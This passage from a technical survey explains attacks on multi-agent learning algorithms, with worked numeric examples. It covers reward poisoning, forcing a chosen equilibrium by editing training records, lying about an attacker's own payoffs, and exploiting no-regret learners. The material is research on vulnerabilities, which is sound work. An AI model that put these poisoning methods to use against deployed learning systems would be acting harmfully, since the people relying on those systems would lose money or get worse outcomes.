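| **Defect, cooperate (target)** | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.75, 0.25 |
| **Defect, defect** | 1, 1 | 3.5, 1.5 | 4.85, 0.15 |
| **Cooperate, cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 3.5 | 4.65, 0.35 |
| **Cooperate, defect** | 0, 5 | 2.5, 2.5 | 4.75, 0.25 |

Each player's target action is better by 1 in the first round and by 0.1 in round 10,000, while the attack cost of a round in the target cell falls from 5 to 0.5. The advantage has to shrink because a constant advantage would keep the cost per round constant too. But it must shrink slowly enough for the total advantage over all rounds to outgrow the players' regret. With this schedule, the total advantage grows as *T*^(3/4) and regret only as √*T*. For a million rounds, *T*^(3/4) is about 31,600 and √*T* is 1,000. Missed rounds and total attack cost also grow as *T*^(3/4), so the attack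 is slower and has a higher cost than the basic one.

The rock-paper-scissors target in the simulations needed this method because row loses to column there, which gives row its lowest payoff. Over the longest run, the two players chose this target combination in 88% of rounds. Row's true payoff in each of those rounds was −1, although the value of the game is 0. Without changing the rewards, no opponent could keep a no-regret learner that far below the value.

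Payoffs such as 0.62 would look strange in rock-paper-scissors, where a player can only win, lose or tie. Ma and colleagues therefore also tested a version that reports only wins and losses, drawn at random so that they average to the intended payoff. It did almost as well as the original, reaching the target in 35% to 88% of rounds. But this version doesn't generally keep the game zero-sum, so players who compared results might sometimes find that both had been told they won.

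### When later rewards outweigh the false one

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table every round. In a sequential problem, an action can also lead to a better or worse state, and the attacker may be unable to make a non-target action look bad enough to cancel the benefit of reaching a better state. Rangi and colleagues show this with a problem that has two states and two steps per episode. At each step, the learner can stay in its current state or switch to the other. Staying gives a reward of 0.25 in the first state and 0.6 in the second, while switching gives a reward of 1 in both. All rewards, true or false, must lie between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants the learner always to stay.

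A learner that starts in the first state and stays twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it switches and then stays, the attacker can report a reward of 0 for the switch, but the learner still gets 0.6 in the second state. Switching therefore looks better by 0.1 even when the attacker reports the lowest reward allowed. An attacker with no lower limit could report −0.2 for the switch and succeed.

The proof assumes that the attacker never falsifies the rewards for staying, because doing so would usually require changing rewards in every episode. But if every episode began in the first state, a learner that always stayed would never see the second, and the attacker could falsify the 0.6 with little total change to the rewards. The example shows that an attack must make large total changes only if episodes regularly begin in both states.

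Liu and Lai (2023), in *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with two learners that avoids this loophole. The agents always receive equal rewards, again between 0 and 1, and the attacker wants both to defect at each step of a two-step episode. Mutual defection at the first step gives each agent 0.2, then leads to a bad state with 90% probability and a good state with 10% probability. If either agent cooperates at the first step, these probabilities are reversed. At the second step, mutual defection gives each agent 0.1 in the bad state and 0.9 in the good state.

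If the attacker leaves the target rewards unchanged, mutual defection earns each agent an average of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.38. An agent that cooperates at the first step and then defects earns at least 0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, even if the attacker reports a 0 for its cooperation. Agents that follow the target still visit both later states regularly, so the attacker would have to keep falsifying any rewards it changed there. It has to make up the difference of 0.44 in every episode, and the total change to the rewards grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

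Liu and Lai also give a condition under which the attacker can succeed by falsifying rewards alone. In every state, the target behavior must give each agent a reward large enough that the attacker can subtract a penalty for deviating without going below 0. The penalty must be at least a small margin plus the most that the agent could gain in the remaining steps, which they take to be the number of remaining steps times the gap between the highest and lowest average rewards. The condition is strict, and it is sufficient but not necessary. In simulations of 10 million episodes, the attack cost grew in proportion to time when the target was to defect everywhere. It grew more slowly when the target was to defect only in the good state and cooperate elsewhere, a target that satisfies the condition.

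These limits are consistent with the results of Ma and colleagues. In a game with one step, there are no later rewards to outweigh, and Liu and Lai's condition only requires every player's target payoff to be above the minimum. If a target payoff is exactly at the minimum, the attacker can still make the target look equally good, and any small addition then makes it look better, so Ma and colleagues can let the addition shrink towards zero. In the sequential examples, the target falls short by a fixed amount, 0.1 or 0.44, so a shrinking addition would eventually be too small.

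An attacker that can also override actions can overcome the limits of changing rewards alone. When the learner deviates from the target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and reports a reward of 0, so the learner gets neither an immediate reward nor access to a better state. Rangi and colleagues prove that this works on a single learner with total manipulation of about √*T*, provided the target actions have positive average rewards. Liu and Lai extend the method to several learners.

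### When one reward reveals another

So far, the attacker could falsify the reward for one action without changing the learner's estimates for the others. Many learners instead describe each action by a list of numbers, called features, and assume that rewards depend on them linearly. Suppose three actions have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½). The learner then takes the third action's reward to be the average of the other two. If the first two rewards are 0.8 and 0.2, the third is 0.5. An attacker can't make the third action look better than both of the others, because an average can't exceed the larger of the two numbers. But it can make the second action look best by making the first action's reward appear to be 0. The third action's reward then appears to be 0.1, which is below the second's 0.2.

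*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general test for linear Markov decision processes, in which both rewards and transitions between states depend linearly on the features. The test is to find false linear rewards that make the target action better than every alternative by the largest possible gap, in every state that the target policy visits. The rewards for target actions must stay the same, and the size of the false reward function is limited. A computer can solve this as a convex quadratic program, a standard type of optimisation problem. If the largest gap is positive, an attacker can impose the target policy on any no-regret learner with total tampering that grows more slowly than time. If it is negative, at least one ordinary learning algorithm, not designed to be robust, resists every attack limited to that rate of tampering.

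The test covers the earlier example from Rangi and colleagues, where the largest gap is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. It also explains why game redesign works so widely. Each cell of a payoff table has its own entry, so the attacker can change one without changing what the players infer about another. The test seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues only when the gap is exactly zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count this case as robust, but their argument for it concerns attackers that leave the target rewards unchanged. The time-varying design succeeds at the edge of the payoff range because it changes those rewards slightly.

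To see whether the test is useful in practice, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues applied it to three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a car on a hill and a pendulum. They trained a neural network to find features that made each task approximately linear, then collected 100 versions of each task that the test classified as vulnerable and 100 that it classified as robust. In runs of up to 20,000 episodes, their attack made the learner adopt the target behaviour in 97% to 100% of the vulnerable versions and failed in 88% to 93% of the robust ones.

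These results support the test as a predictor, but a system's owner could not rely on it as a guarantee. The test could classify the same task as vulnerable or robust depending on which features the network learned, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues say that their theory may not hold for the original, nonlinear task. A finding of robustness also applies to only one target policy. An attacker who can't impose that policy with little change to the rewards may be able to impose a slightly different one that serves the same purpose almost as well.

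## How does the kind of game change the task of planting a false equilibrium?

In a zero-sum game, an attacker can plant a false equilibrium by controlling only the payoffs at the target and those where one player departs from it. In a general-sum game, other equilibria can remain after such a change. The main attack on general-sum games therefore makes each player's target action dominant, which requires more data and often larger changes to the payoffs.

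In these attacks, the attacker edits a fixed record of past play, such as the historical prices that some trading programs train on. The learners estimate the payoffs from the edited record and look for an equilibrium. A game can have several equilibria, and the learners might choose any of them. If driving on the left and driving on the right are both equilibria, for example, an attacker who wants everyone on the left has to eliminate the other equilibrium.

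### Every game that fits the data

A learner can only estimate the payoffs from a record. If a cell of the payoff table appears *N* times, the learner can average its *N* rewards, but the true payoff may differ from that average by an error ρ, which typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*. Many payoff tables are therefore consistent with the same record. Some learning algorithms assume payoffs near the bottom of the plausible range and others near the top, and the attacker may not know which kind it faces. Wu and colleagues therefore required the target to be the only solution of every plausible game, both in their 2022 attack on general-sum games and in their 2023 attack on zero-sum games.

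To meet this requirement, the attacker has to make the lowest plausible payoff for the target action exceed the highest plausible payoff for the alternative by a small margin ι. If the possible error in each average, ρ, is 0.1 and ι is 0.01, the two averages must differ by at least 0.21. A larger record reduces the errors but gives the attacker more entries to change, since moving the average of *N* rewards by 0.21 requires changing them by a total of 0.21*N*.

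### Making the target dominant

The 2022 attack works with any number of players. Each learner sees everyone's past actions but only its own rewards, and the attacker assumes only that a learner with a dominant action will play it. The attacker changes the rewards until each player's target action beats every alternative by at least ι, whatever the others do. These conditions are linear inequalities in the rewards, so a linear program can find the smallest change to the rewards that satisfies them.

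The attacker could instead use methods designed for single learners and poison each player separately. Wu and colleagues show with this game that doing so can be wasteful:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Action 2** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the attacker wants both players to choose action 1. It already gives each player 1 more than action 2, whatever the other player does, so with enough data the attacker doesn't have to change anything. But a single-learner attack ignores the other player's actions and compares only the average reward for each action. The row player gets 3 or 1 from action 1 and 2 or 0 from action 2, with the higher reward in each case when the column player chooses action 1. If the players chose different actions 18 times, nine times each way, and the same action twice, once for each action, then action 1 averages (3 + 9 × 1) /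 10 = 1.2 and action 2 averages (9 × 2 + 0) / 10 = 1.8. The column player's averages are the same. To close a gap of 0.6 over ten rewards for each player, the attacker would have to change the rewards by at least 12 in total.

The total change to the rewards that the joint attack requires depends on the dominance gaps, which measure how far the target action falls short of beating the best alternative by the required margin. There is one gap for each player and each combination of the other players' actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the target is mutual cooperation, each player has a gap of 5 − 3 = 2 against a cooperator and 1 − 0 = 1 against a defector, ignoring margins and errors. The gaps add up to 6, so if every cell appears *N* times, the smallest total change that works is 6*N*. If some cells appear more often than others, this minimum lies between the sum of the gaps times the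 smallest count and the same sum times the largest.

With *n* players who have *A* actions each, there are *n* × *A*^(*n*−1) gaps, so the total change to the rewards can grow exponentially with the number of players. Suppose payoffs range from −1 to 1, and the target action always yields −1 while every other action yields 1. Each gap is then at least 2. With two actions each, the total change is at least 8*N* for two players and 10,240*N* for ten. Wu and colleagues describe this as a consequence of assuming so little about the learners. However, the record grows just as fast, from 8*N* rewards to 10,240*N*, so the average change per reward is about 1 in both cases.

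The need for data may be a bigger obstacle. Every combination of actions must appear at least once in every state and period. With ten players and two actions each, that means 1,024 combinations for each state and period. Wu and colleagues prove that the attack can't work against all learners if even one combination is missing, because a learner can assume that the target action does badly there and the attacker has no recorded reward to change.

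In a game with several periods, the attacker works backwards from the last one and allows for accumulating errors. Later rewards can block an attack during learning, but they don't block this one, because the attacker can rewrite them in the record too and has to do so only once. If rewards lie between −*b* and *b* and there are *H* periods, an attack exists whenever ι ≤ 2*b* − (*H* + 1)ρ. With enough data, a small margin ι always satisfies this condition, whatever the true rewards are.

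### Making a Nash equilibrium unique

In 2023, Wu and colleagues replaced dominance with a weaker requirement for two-player zero-sum games. Each player's target action only has to be the best reply to the other's. If both actions are strictly the best replies, the target is a strict Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, a pair of pure actions is the only Nash equilibrium exactly when it is strict.

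In a zero-sum game, a strict equilibrium must be the only equilibrium. Suppose that rock against rock is strict, but that the column player uses some other strategy, *d*, in another equilibrium. All equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same value, and pairing one player's strategy from one equilibrium with the opponent's strategy from another gives a further equilibrium. Rock against *d* would therefore have the same value as rock against rock. But because rock against rock is strict, the column player does worse by playing *d* against rock than by playing rock, so the two values cannot be equal. The column player must therefore play rock in every equilibrium, and the same argument applies to the row player.

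The attacker can therefore ignore any cell in which both players deviate from the target. The table below gives the row player's payoffs in rock-paper-scissors when the target is rock for both players, the record contains each cell once, ρ = 0 and ι = 0.01. Cells not shown keep their true payoffs.

| Row, column | True payoff | After Nash attack | After dominance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock, rock (target)** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
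| **Rock, paper** | −1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **Paper, rock** | 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| **Scissors, paper** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Paper, scissors** | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Total change** | | 2.02 | 4.02 |

After the Nash attack, a player who leaves rock while the other stays on it loses 0.01 or 1 instead of getting 0. The dominance attack must also make rock the best choice against an opponent who plays paper or scissors, which doubles the total change to the rewards. The Nash attack also requires less data, because the attacker needs entries only in the target's row and column. These make up 5 of the 9 cells here and 19 of 100 if each player has ten actions. But the attacker must assume that each learner expects the other to play its part in the equilibrium.

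Each possible payoff table can be treated as a point, with one coordinate for each cell. The condition that paper against rock gives row at least 0.01 less than rock against rock keeps only the points on one side of a flat boundary. Together, all such conditions leave a polytope, a region with flat sides, which contains the games where the target is strict by the required margin. The tables consistent with the record form another polytope, a box whose width along each coordinate is twice the error ρ. The attacker moves this box by changing rewards, and wants to get all of it inside the region with the smallest total change. A linear program can find that change because the conditions are linear and the total is a sum of absolute changes. For Markov games, Wu and colleagues apply the same idea in every state and period, using the total payoff from that point onwards. They draw a slightly larger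 box around the plausible games to keep the calculation manageable, so the attack they find may change rewards more than necessary.

They also tested the attack on a version of matching pennies with random rewards. With 100 records per cell, the average cost was about 99 for the Nash attack and 198 for the 2022 dominance attack. This probably overstates the saving, since the cost would double if it included changes to both players' rewards for the dominance attack but only one number per pair of rewards for the Nash attack. In standard matching pennies with one record per cell, if both attacks keep the game zero-sum and each pair is counted once, the Nash attack has a cost of 2.01 and the dominance attack 2.02. The Nash attack does have an advantage in rock-paper-scissors, because the dominance attack has to change more cells there.

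### Choosing the mixture and the value

The 2023 attack can install only pure strategies. To see why, suppose the payoff for heads against heads in matching pennies might be 1 or 1.1. In equilibrium, each player shows heads 50% of the time if the payoff is 1 and about 48.8% of the time if it is 1.1. No mixture is the equilibrium of both games, so an attacker can't make one mixture the only solution for learners who are uncertain about the payoffs.

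*Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* therefore assumes that the players of a zero-sum game know the modified payoffs exactly. Whoever modifies the game can then install a mixed equilibrium and choose the game's value, which determines how much one player earns at the other's expense. A malicious designer may prefer a mixed equilibrium because most games have one, so players are less likely to be suspicious.

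A mixed equilibrium is unique if it meets two conditions. First, against the opponent's mixture, all the actions a player uses must earn it the same payoff, and all the actions it doesn't use must earn it strictly less. Second, the equations that make the players indifferent among the actions they use must have only one solution. The second condition is needed because, in a game where every payoff is 0, all actions earn the same but every pair of mixtures is an equilibrium. The equations can have a single solution only if both players mix over the same number of actions. If they do, and payoffs must lie between −*b* and *b*, a game that meets both conditions exists for any value strictly between these limits.

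The condition that the equations have one solution isn't linear, so the algorithm leaves it out at first. It finds the smallest change to the payoffs that satisfies the other conditions, using a linear program if the size of the change is measured as a sum of absolute changes. Then it adds a tiny random multiple of a generalised rock-paper-scissors game, whose only equilibrium is the target and whose value is 0. This preserves the equilibrium and the value, and with probability 1 it leaves the equations with a single solution. The designer can make this extra change as small as they like. For random games with 512 actions per player, the algorithm took roughly ten seconds on a laptop.

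One example is a simple version of two-finger Morra, a game with these payoffs to the row player:

| | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2, −3 | 2.04, −2.86 |
| **Row 2** | −3, 4 | −2.86, 4 |

In the original game, each player chooses the first action with probability 7/12, and the row player loses an average of 1/12 per round. The modification makes the game fair without changing the equilibrium. The total change is about 0.327, slightly less than the 0.333 needed to add 1/12 to every payoff.

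The designer incurs this cost once, when it edits the table. If it instead incurs a cost each time the players reach a changed cell, as in game redesign, it can install a pure target with no lasting cost by changing only the other cells in the target's row and column.

### Why the method fails in general-sum games

Consider a game in which two players want to choose the same action, preferably A:

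| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

An attacker who wants both players to choose A still has something to do even though A against A is already a strict equilibrium, because B against B is one too. The proof for zero-sum games doesn't apply here because the two equilibria have different payoffs, and combining the row player's strategy from one with the column player's strategy from the other gives both players 0 and isn't an equilibrium.

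The attacker could eliminate the equilibrium in which both players choose B by raising row's payoff for playing A against B from 0 to 1.01. A would then be dominant for row, and column's best reply would be A. The attacker could instead raise column's payoff for playing A against B by the same amount. Either change alters the rewards by a total of 1.01 if each cell appears once. The dominance attack makes both changes, for a total of 2.02.

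A linear program can't search through all such attacks at once. The average of two solutions to a set of linear inequalities is always another solution. Averaging the two changes above, however, raises each player's payoff for A against B to only 0.505. Each player still gets 1 for B against B, so B against B is an equilibrium again. The games in which the target is the only equilibrium therefore don't form a polytope. In a game this small the attacker could compare the two options, but larger games can have many more.

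The dominance attack avoids this problem because its conditions are linear in every game. It also works on learners that see only their own rewards, because it makes A dominant for both players and neither needs to know the other's payoffs. If the attacker changes only row's payoffs, column's rewards stay the same, so column can't tell that row now has a dominant action and may still choose B.

### Lying about the attacker's own payoffs

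An attacker may be unable to deceive a victim about the victim's own payoffs. In McMahan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Inception*, the attacker is one of the players and lies about its own payoffs instead. In the paper's example, the victim picks the row and the attacker picks the column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **D** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the victim knows these payoffs, it expects the attacker to play L, because L gives the attacker 5 more than R against U and the same as R against D. The victim therefore plays D and gets 1, while the attacker gets 0. If the attacker instead spreads false information that makes R look dominant, the victim expects R and plays U. The attacker then plays L and gets 5, while the victim gets 0. If the attacker had to keep its word, its best option would be to commit to playing L half the time. The victim would then be willing to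 play U, and the attacker would average 2.5.

The attacker can't always get the victim to take the action it wants this way, because the victim still knows its own payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, no lie about the attacker's payoffs would make a rational victim cooperate, since defecting is better for the victim whatever the attacker does. McMahan and colleagues give an efficient method for finding the best lie among those that make one of the attacker's actions look dominant. For each action, the attacker works out how the victim would respond if it expected that action, then how much the attacker could earn against that response. In a Markov game, the attacker repeats this in each state, working backwards from the last period.

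A victim that knows the game is zero-sum can work out the attacker's payoffs by reversing the signs of its own, so it has no reason to believe a lie about them. A victim that isn't sure the game is zero-sum can still be fooled. In matching pennies, the row player could claim that it always prefers to show tails. If column believed this and showed heads, row could show heads too and win. But column could protect itself without giving anything up by ignoring the claim and showing heads half the time. In the general-sum example, the victim loses out by ignoring the attacker's claims, because it can guarantee itself only ½ by choosing U and D equally often but gets 1 if it knows the attacker's true payoffs.

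The attack targets a victim that chooses its strategy in advance. A victim that learned from repeated play would see the attacker choosing L and could switch to D.

### Poisoning one player to move the rest

Yao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning*, return to false rewards, but their attacker poisons only one player. The players learn by repeated play and observe only the payoffs of the actions they take. They choose from continuous ranges, as when firms decide how much to produce, and the game is strongly monotone. This means that if *x* and *x*′ are two combinations of actions and *v*ᵢ is the slope of player *i*'s payoff with respect to its own action, then

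Σᵢ (*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ) · (*v*ᵢ(*x*′) − *v*ᵢ(*x*)) ≤ −β‖*x*′ − *x*‖²

for some positive number β. Such a game has exactly one equilibrium. Some zero-sum games satisfy this condition, as do general-sum games such as Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. Matching pennies doesn't, because each player's payoff changes linearly with its own probability of showing heads.

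Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. Each firm's best reply is half the difference between 12 and the other's output, so in equilibrium both produce 4 and earn 16. An attacker poisons one firm's rewards by replacing its payoff for each output *q* with the true payoff for *q* + δ, plus a correction that depends on the other firm's output. The shift lowers the victim's apparent best reply by δ, and the correction makes the false payoff equal the true one when the victim produces this lower output. The attacker therefore changes rewards only while the firms are still learning.

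| | Victim's output and profit | Rival's output and profit |
|---|---|---|
| **No attack** | 4, 16 | 4, 16 |
| **Best reply lowered by 1.5** | 2, 10 | 5, 25 |
| **Best reply raised by 1.5** | 6, 18 | 3, 9 |

In the second row, if the victim tried its true best reply of 3.5, it would earn 12.25 but observe a reward of only 7.75. In the third row, the victim benefits. It produces the output it would have chosen if it could have committed before its rival, and the rival loses almost half its profit even though nobody has changed its rewards.

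Yao and colleagues prove that, if the victim's payoff function is smooth enough, this kind of attack works on any learning algorithm that converges to the equilibrium at a polynomial rate. The attack makes the players converge to a point at least a fixed distance from the equilibrium, and its total cost grows more slowly than the number of rounds, *T*. For the faster of the two algorithms they analyse, the cost grows no faster than *T*^(5/6). They also find that algorithms that converge faster are more vulnerable.

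The attack has practical limits. The attacker needs to know the victim's payoff function and best reply to every combination of the other players' actions. To push the others in a particular direction, it must also know how each player's payoff slope changes with everyone's choices. The guaranteed shift shrinks as more players join, and in Cournot competition with *n* firms it is proportional to 1/*n*.

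The attack requires the altered game to have a single equilibrium, but the game doesn't have to be zero-sum. Strong monotonicity guarantees a single equilibrium if δ is small enough, and in Cournot competition δ can be any size. In the coordination game above, however, the attacker has to change the payoffs enough to eliminate the unwanted equilibrium.

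## How much can a player gain from a learner in a zero-sum game?

An optimizer can't change the learner's rewards, and in a zero-sum game it can earn only slightly more than the value of the game from a no-regret learner. Its total surplus over that value can keep growing as long as the game lasts, but the surplus per round shrinks towards zero. In a million rounds of matching pennies with 1 at stake in each, an optimizer can expect to win at most about 500 from a typical learner.

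### Why the learner's regret sets a ceiling

Deng and colleagues prove this limit for every constant-sum game. For a zero-sum game with value *V*, played for *T* rounds by a learner whose regret is *R*, the proof has three steps:

1. The shares of rounds in which the optimizer played each of its actions form a mixed strategy. By the definition of the value, the learner has an action that holds this strategy to at most *V* per round.
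2. If the learner had played that action in every round, the optimizer would have earned at most *VT*.
3. The learner did at most *R* worse than that, and whatever it lost, the optimizer won. The optimizer therefore earned at most *VT* + *R*.

A no-regret learner's regret *R* grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T*, so the extra amount the optimizer can gain per round, *R*/*T*, approaches zero. The proof doesn't depend on how the optimizer chooses its moves, so this limit also holds for an optimizer that reacts to everything the learner has done. For exponential weights in matching pennies, Hartline's regret bound is about 3,330 over a million rounds, or 0.0033 per round.

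The limit on a player's gain holds only while its opponent is still learning, so it doesn't apply to attacks on robots that have finished training. The third step also requires one player's gain to equal the other's loss. In a general-sum game, the learner's regret limits only its own losses, and an optimizer can sometimes gain a fixed extra amount in every round.

### An exact account of the surplus

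In *Noise Shapes the Surplus*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis replace the inequality with an equation:

surplus = *R* − *T* × (*V* − *v*)

Here *v* is what the optimizer's average play would earn per round against the best reply to it. The equation follows because the learner's best single action would have held the optimizer's total payoff to *vT*. The learner's regret is therefore the optimizer's total payoff minus *vT*, and the surplus is that total minus *VT*.

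In the four rounds of matching pennies from the first section, the row player showed heads, heads, heads, tails and won 2 overall, while the column player's regret was 4. The row player showed heads 75% of the time, which loses an average of 0.5 per round to a column player who always shows tails. The row player therefore gave up 4 × 0.5 = 2 by showing heads too often, leaving a surplus of 4 − 2 = 2.

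A max-min strategy is one that guarantees the value of the game, such as an even mixture of heads and tails in matching pennies. The equation implies that a successful optimizer has to stay close to a max-min strategy on average. If it shows heads in 60% of a million rounds, it gives up 200,000, far more than the 3,330 it could recover from the learner's regret. To break even, it must show heads between about 49.8% and 50.2% of the time. It can still profit by choosing when to show heads.

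### Waiting for the learner to drop bad actions

The size of the surplus depends on the learning rule. Most of the results concern follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), a family of rules that includes exponential weights. In each round, an FTRL learner picks the mixed strategy *y* that maximises

η × (total past reward of *y*) − *h*(*y*)

where *h* is a penalty that discourages the learner from concentrating on a few actions. The learning rate η controls how strongly the learner responds to past rewards. Up to constants, the standard bound on its regret is 1/η + η*T*. The first term comes from the learner's slow start and the second from its adjustments in each round. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *No Coin Left Behind*, show that an optimizer can extract surpluses of both sizes. They assume that the learner sees what each of its actions would have earned on average against the optimizer's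 mixed strategy.

The simplest method is to play a max-min strategy and wait. Add a third action to matching pennies, "pass", which costs the column player 1 whatever row does. If row shows heads half the time, column's heads and tails both earn 0 on average, so pass is its only inferior action. An exponential-weights learner doesn't know this at first and passes a third of the time. After *t* rounds, its total for pass is *t* lower than its totals for the other two, and it passes with probability

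*e*^(−η*t*) / (2 + *e*^(−η*t*)).

Row wins 1 on each pass. Over a long game, this totals about ln(3/2)/η, or 0.405/η. If η = 0.001, row wins about 405, most of it in the first few thousand rounds. With *N* inferior actions instead of one, the surplus is of order *N*/η.

The penalty *h* also affects how the learner drops an inferior action. With exponential weights, the action's probability keeps shrinking but never reaches 0. A learner with a Euclidean penalty, which is half the sum of the squared probabilities, stops using the action after a finite time.

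### Exploiting where the learner settles

A player gains nothing by waiting in ordinary matching pennies, because heads and tails are equally good replies to an even mixture of the two. But when several replies are equally good, the learner may settle on a mixture of them that another strategy could beat.

For example, suppose row wins 2 instead of 1 when both coins show heads. Row's max-min strategy is now to show heads 40% of the time, which earns 0.2 per round against either reply. An exponential-weights learner shows heads half the time when its two actions have equal total payoffs. Row would then earn ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = 0.5 per round by always showing heads. If row did this for long, the learner would switch to tails.

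Row can instead show heads slightly more often than 40% of the time. At first, each extra round of heads, played in place of its usual mixture, earns row 0.3 more than the value. The learner gradually shows heads less often, and the gain disappears once the learner's frequency of heads falls to 40%. With η = 0.001, this takes the equivalent of about 135 extra rounds of heads and earns row a total surplus of about 20. Halving the learning rate doubles the surplus, so the surplus is of order 1/η.

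Over a million rounds, row would play heads 40.008% of the time. In the equation, it would lose about 162 by leaving its max-min strategy but gain about 182 from the learner's regret.

### Alternating moves in matching pennies

In ordinary matching pennies, an even mixture is also the learner's equilibrium strategy, so neither of these methods works. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) shows that the row player can profit by alternating between tails and heads.

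In the first round, an exponential-weights learner has no record and shows heads half the time. Row shows tails and earns 0 on average. Column's total for heads is now 1 and its total for tails is −1, so in the second round it shows heads with probability

*e*^η / (*e*^η + *e*^(−η)),

which is slightly more than half. Row shows heads and earns an average of tanh η, which is almost exactly η when η is small. Both of column's totals are then back to 0, and row can start again. It earns about η every two rounds, or η*T*/2 over the whole game. Row's average play is an even mixture, so it gives up nothing, and its surplus equals the learner's regret.

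If the learner sets η to 1/√*T*, the surplus is about √*T*/2:

| Rounds | Learning rate | Total surplus | Surplus per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.005 |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 500 | 0.0005 |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 5,000 | 0.00005 |

These are averages over the learner's random choices. Over a million rounds, luck gives the result a standard deviation of about 1,000, so an optimizer that plays perfectly would still finish behind in about 31% of games. A longer game doesn't improve its chances, because both the surplus and the standard deviation grow as √*T*.

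A learner could avoid this loss in matching pennies by setting η to 0 and showing heads half the time forever. But it would then lose 0.3 more than necessary in every round of the version where two heads pay 2. A learner that doesn't know the game has to balance these risks. If it learns faster, it loses less to waiting and to strategies that exploit where it settles, but more to alternation. According to Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, the learner minimises its total loss by setting η in proportion to 1/√*T*, which leaves a surplus of order √*T*.

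Alternation works in any zero-sum game where the learner has two equally good replies to a max-min strategy, provided those replies earn different payoffs against at least one of the actions in that strategy. The optimizer splits the max-min strategy into two mixtures that average back to it, each favoring a different reply. In games with random payoffs between −1 and 1 and ten actions per player, *No Coin Left Behind* proves that this is possible with a probability of about 99%. But the surplus it guarantees over a million rounds against exponential weights with η = 0.001 is less than a billionth of a point. The theorem therefore establishes how the surplus grows with η and *T*, but not that it is large enough to matter in a typical game.

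### How hard it is to find the best strategy

An optimizer can find a good strategy for a zero-sum game efficiently. Assos and colleagues first consider replicator dynamics, a version of exponential weights that updates continuously instead of once per round. Against this learner, the optimizer's total is

(1/η) × [ln *m* − ln Σᵢ *e*^(−η*Tu*ᵢ)]

where *m* is the number of the learner's actions and *u*ᵢ is what the optimizer's average strategy earns per round against action *i*. The order of its moves doesn't appear in this formula, so it can do no better than to play one fixed mixture throughout. Finding the best mixture is a convex optimisation problem, which a computer can solve efficiently, although Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis corrected the original estimate of the running time, which had wrongly left out its growth with the number of rounds. The resulting total is at least *VT* and at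 most *VT* + (ln *m*)/η. In the game where two heads pay 2, this method gives the mixture with 40.008% heads.

A learner that updates once per round always lags slightly behind one that updates continuously. The same fixed mixture earns at least as much against it, and Assos and colleagues prove that, if payoffs lie between −1 and 1, no strategy can earn more than η*T*/2 above the best total against continuous updating. In matching pennies, the best fixed mixture earns 0 and alternation earns almost η*T*/2, so alternation is nearly optimal there.

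The optimizer doesn't have to randomise either. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) considers an optimizer that looks only one round ahead and plays the best single action against the learner's current mixture. It earns at least the value of the game in every round, and its total is within the learner's regret bound of the best possible. This guarantee is weak, because the optimizer's total surplus over the value can't exceed the regret bound anyway. But the rule works very well in matching pennies. When the learner's totals are equal, row can show either side of the coin. The learner then leans towards the side that would have beaten it, and row's best reply is to switch to that side, so row ends up alternating without planning ahead.

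They also prove that an optimizer can use a fixed schedule of single actions to collect the surpluses from waiting and from alternation. To profit from waiting, it only has to play each action about as often as the max-min strategy requires, in any order. In the example with "pass", row could show heads for the first half of the game and tails for the second, and lose at most 2 of the 405. The order matters for alternation, so the optimizer keeps the number of times it has played each action within one of the target throughout the game. In general-sum games, by contrast, no efficient method can always find a nearly optimal sequence against common mean-based learners unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

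### Noisy feedback and falling learning rates

So far, the learner has seen exact payoffs and kept the same learning rate. In practice, a goalkeeper may rely on inaccurate reports about a penalty taker, and an advertising platform has to estimate how often people click. Many learners also lower their learning rate over time because they don't know how long the game will last. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* examines an FTRL learner with inexact payoffs and a decreasing learning rate. The optimizer knows the learning rule but can't see the errors in the learner's totals, and its sequence of strategies doesn't depend on them. The rates below apply to errors that average zero and have finite variance.

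A falling learning rate greatly reduces what the optimizer can earn by waiting. In the example with "pass", if the learning rate in round *t* is 1/√*t*, the learner responds strongly at first and soon stops passing, so row wins only about 1.3 in total however long the game lasts. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that, against learners with an exponential-weights or Euclidean penalty, any fixed strategy chosen without regard to the game's length earns at most a constant surplus, with or without noise.

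The other two methods can still produce a growing surplus:

| Method | Constant rate η, no noise | Rate falling as 1/√*t* |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Order *N*/η | At most a constant |
| Exploiting where the learner settles | Order 1/η | Order √*T* |
| Alternating | Order η*T* | Order √*T* |

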